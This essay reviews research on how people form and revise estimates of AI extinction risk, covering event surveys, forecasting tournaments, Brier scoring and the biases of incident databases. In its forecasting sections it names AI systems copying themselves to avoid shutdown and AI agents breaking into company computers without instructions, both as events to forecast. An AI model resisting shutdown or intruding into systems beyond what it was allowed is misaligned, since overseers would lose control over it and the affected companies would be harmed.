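On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book the talk was based on, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven probability ranges for AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys, about half of the attendees.

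The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
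| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups arrived with similar estimates, so the difference between them developed during the evening. If the newcomers had only been learning what the experts already knew, they should not have ended up more worried than the experts. But there were just ten experts, and only two of them changed their answer.

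Confidence also rose, by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale among people who had known a little. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a good speaker would probably make listeners more confident whether or not the speaker was right. They also calculate that the shifts were 3,734 times more likely if listeners tended to raise their estimates than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This is strong evidence that estimates rose, but it doesn't indicate whether AI will kill anyone.

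The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could come from asking people the same question again in a room where a speaker had just argued for one answer. The study's two authors were the speaker and the moderator. It covered one talk to a self-selected audience, 93 percent of whom already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Wording and content

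Critics often object to describing AI in human-like language, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", because they expect it to mislead readers about what the technology can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Most of them read seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about either the models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend videos and products, in a randomly assigned version that used human-like language or described the same things mechanically. On 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control and confidence in safety testing, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions.

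A further 97 people read a "doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, and the evidence favoured no change in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The packet therefore changed people's general opinion of AI more clearly than their belief in loss of control, one of the main routes to catastrophe. We would expect this if they were using the affect heuristic, though the group was small.

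The evidence for a change in confidence about safety testing is weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. This matters little in the main experiment, because readers of both versions answered the same questions. But the researchers compared the doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so the second set of questions may simply have prompted more doubtful answers. The question about AI's effect on society avoids this problem because it was the same both times.

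This experiment and Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiment suggest that content can change how people judge AI risks within minutes. Style seems to matter much less in a single session, though years of reading about machines that "think" could have an effect that one session is too short to detect.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Another way to move people's risk estimates is to put them in a story about the harm. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives after something has gone wrong. It asks about a person's circumstances, drafts an opening and suggests the next few words whenever the writer pauses. In one experiment (1,007 people), users wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist doctor after cuts to science funding. In another (894 people), they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.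 Comparison groups either read an expert-written story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Effect of the system, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert-written story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert-written story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
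| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

Closeness here means how concrete and personally relevant the risk felt. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations means the average user of the system felt closer to the risk than about 64 percent of those who read the story. The effect on policy support was much less consistent. The researchers suspect that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security.

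Neither experiment concerned AI risk or asked anyone for a probability. Some participants did learn something true about their exposure to a risk. Several realised, for example, that their card payments depended on satellites. Knowing this helps people judge how bad an attack would be, but not how likely one is.

A similar system could help people picture AI harms that are hard to imagine, but it would presumably work just as well for harms that will never happen. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that somebody could use their system to make manufactured risks feel personal. Some users resisted, and one called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, but attitudes also moved more there, so disbelief was not much of a safeguard.

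The effects on closeness were larger among people who knew less about the subject, as were the changes in estimates at Harvard. The AI researchers in Field's survey hardly changed their views after reading warnings. Newcomers may change theirs more because they have more to learn, or because they are less able to spot a weak argument. Both explanations predict the same shifts, so only later events could show which is right.

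### Four months of paid argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether well-informed people who disagree can change each other's estimates, a harder test than whether newcomers can be moved. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons, and could earn money both for accuracy and for persuading others.

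Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially change either side's estimates. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median AI expert ended with a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster with 2.13 percent. The two groups' estimates for extinction differed by a factor of about eight.

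Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if people were weighing evidence methodically. They suggest that participants looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long term. These findings are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, since someone could have good reasons to expect a calm decade followed by a dangerous one.

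The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, former participants complained of hastily written notes, large teams of near-anonymous usernames and replies that took more than a week. One wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on AI risk.

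Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the danger. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the future, their lower estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters did better only at predicting one another, and that they are a small social group who had often discussed forecasts together.

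Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the various threats. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, perhaps because they believed AI risk had received too little money so far.

### Scoring the short-term forecasts

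By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Both the experts and the superforecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given that outcome an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

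This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on the speed of AI progress. The four results are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved quickly. They also provide little evidence about danger. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate change in general.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. On such questions, someone who always expects nothing dramatic will score very well until something dramatic happens. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so the median of a large panel is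 usually a better guide than one famous expert.

The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that good short-term forecasters would share a view of the long-term risks. Many more questions come due in 2030, which will give the comparison more data.

### Looking for events that would settle the argument

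The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more direct discussion. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks, during which the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the project as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

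The two camps' main task was to find "cruxes", events that would be settled by about 2030 and would change their minds about an existential catastrophe by 2100. If a worried person and a sceptic can agree in advance on what each would conclude from an event's outcome, that outcome can narrow a disagreement that argument can't.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. It is unclear whether the discussion caused even the fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

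One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Even strong evidence can leave most of the gap in place. In the institute's example, a sceptic who starts at 1 percent might rise to 3.4 percent if an alarming event occurs, which more than triples the estimate but leaves it far from 25 percent.

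Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have prevented agreement. They began from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory. The worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the median worried participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group giving a 40 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics giving 30 percent.

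These results are less discouraging than they look. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an opponent on other subjects reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect them more than theory. The break-in at Hugging Face was a demonstration of roughly that kind, and asking the same 22 people again would show whether it affected the sceptics as they had predicted.

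### From a vague harm to a score

Anyone can use the tournament's basic method on a smaller scale by replacing a vague harm with dated, checkable events, writing down a probability for each, scoring the forecasts once the outcomes are known, and adjusting later estimates.

Defining the event takes the most work. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) offer a template in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*: how many harmful events of a given kind occur in a given period among people or systems with a given exposure? They apply it to the fear that chatbots encourage suicide by asking how many conversations a year in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm include a response that encourages the user or fails to discourage them.

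Combining OpenAI's figures with data on web traffic, they estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose while their share fell from 60 to 33 percent. People who predicted more harm and people who predicted safer chatbots could both claim to be right, so the question has to specify a total or a rate. These estimates are rough. OpenAI measured its models' responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so the true share of bad responses may well be lower.

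A forecast also needs a deadline and a source that will settle it, and that source should be public. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's SB 53 does not require developers to publish their incident reports, so a question about an individual report might never get an answer.

People's risk estimates can change greatly depending on whether they give them as odds or percentages. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed to a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when it asked for a percentage. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. Experts may be less susceptible, but it is sensible to give small probabilities in both forms and check that they agree.

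For scoring, a common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, people get the best average score by stating what they believe, so exaggerating for effect worsens their score.

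Suppose two people forecast whether, by the end of 2027, another company will confirm that AI agents broke into its computers without instructions to do so. The sceptic says 5 percent and the worrier says 40 percent. If it happens, the sceptic scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the worrier scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the worrier did much better, although neither thought the event more likely than not. One result is still poor evidence of who forecasts better, as a longer record shows.

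| What happens | Sceptic (5%) | Worrier (40%) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single event occurs | 0.9025 | 0.36 | Worrier |
| The single event does not occur | 0.0025 | 0.16 | Sceptic |
| 2 of 10 similar events occur (average) | 0.1825 | 0.20 | Sceptic |
| 3 of 10 similar events occur (average) | 0.2725 | 0.22 | Worrier |

If they give the same forecasts each time, the worrier scores better in the long run only if such events happen more than 22.5 percent of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. If the true rate is 22.5 percent, neither is well calibrated. Ten events would be too few to show reliably which of them is more accurate.

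The last step is to update. The worrier had given the event a 40 percent chance and the sceptic 5 percent. An onlooker who trusted them equally would have forecast 22.5 percent, but should now give the worrier eight times as much weight as the sceptic. The onlooker's forecast for the next event of the same kind then rises to about 36 percent. The event should not much change the onlooker's view of deepfakes or unemployment, which depend on different things.

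### Databases that inherit the news

A forecaster usually starts from how often something has happened before. For AI harms, the obvious sources are public incident databases, which rely heavily on news reports. They therefore share the bias towards dramatic events that Lichtenstein and colleagues found in a local newspaper.

These databases can miss a great deal, as the chatbot example shows. For 2024, one database had two cases that matched the question, and another had one after the researchers removed duplicates and general warnings. The estimate for the same year was 2.4 million conversations. Most of those would never make the news, because nobody died and nobody else saw them.

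Recorded incidents are not a random sample. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that the method favours acute and alarming events that reach the courts. Dependence on a chatbot may build up over months and rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9 percent of incidents in one database were in the United States and only 5.9 percent in China. A forecaster who took these figures at face value would conclude that AI causes about eight times as much harm in the United States as in China.

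Even the number of news reports attached to an incident poorly measures how much attention it received. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of them. One such volunteer described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

Trends in incident counts are no more reliable than the totals. A count could rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also describes the opposite bias, in which reporters lose interest in incidents as they become routine, and suggests that this underreporting may be the larger effect. A harm could therefore become more common while its count falls.

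Forecasters who score themselves against such a database may get better at predicting what editors will publish. They can avoid this by treating its counts as a minimum and choosing questions they can check against better records, such as payrolls for job losses or crash reports for driverless cars. Some harms have no such records. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not announce themselves and failed attempts go unreported. In such cases they recommend giving no estimate, which at least shows where someone needs to collect data.

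### Extinction has no track record

Scoring forecasts relies on repetition, but human extinction can't be repeated, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent will get a Brier score of about 0.00001 and the experts' estimate of 3 percent will get 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the difference would not show that the experts were wrong, because an event with a 3 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

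Many similar cases would help distinguish a 3 percent risk from a 0.38 percent risk. If 100 independent worlds each faced a 3 percent risk, the chance that all of them survived would be about 5 percent. If the risk were 0.38 percent, that chance would be about 68 percent. But people can observe only one world, and only while it still has people in it, so their survival so far is weak evidence that the risk is low.

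Forecasters can still be scored on their predictions of events that might come before extinction, such as an AI system copying itself to avoid being shut down. Estimates of the danger should rise if several such events happen, and fall if they keep not happening as AI becomes more capable. The size of the change depends on how closely a forecaster thinks these events are tied to extinction, which the worried participants and the sceptics disagreed about from the start.
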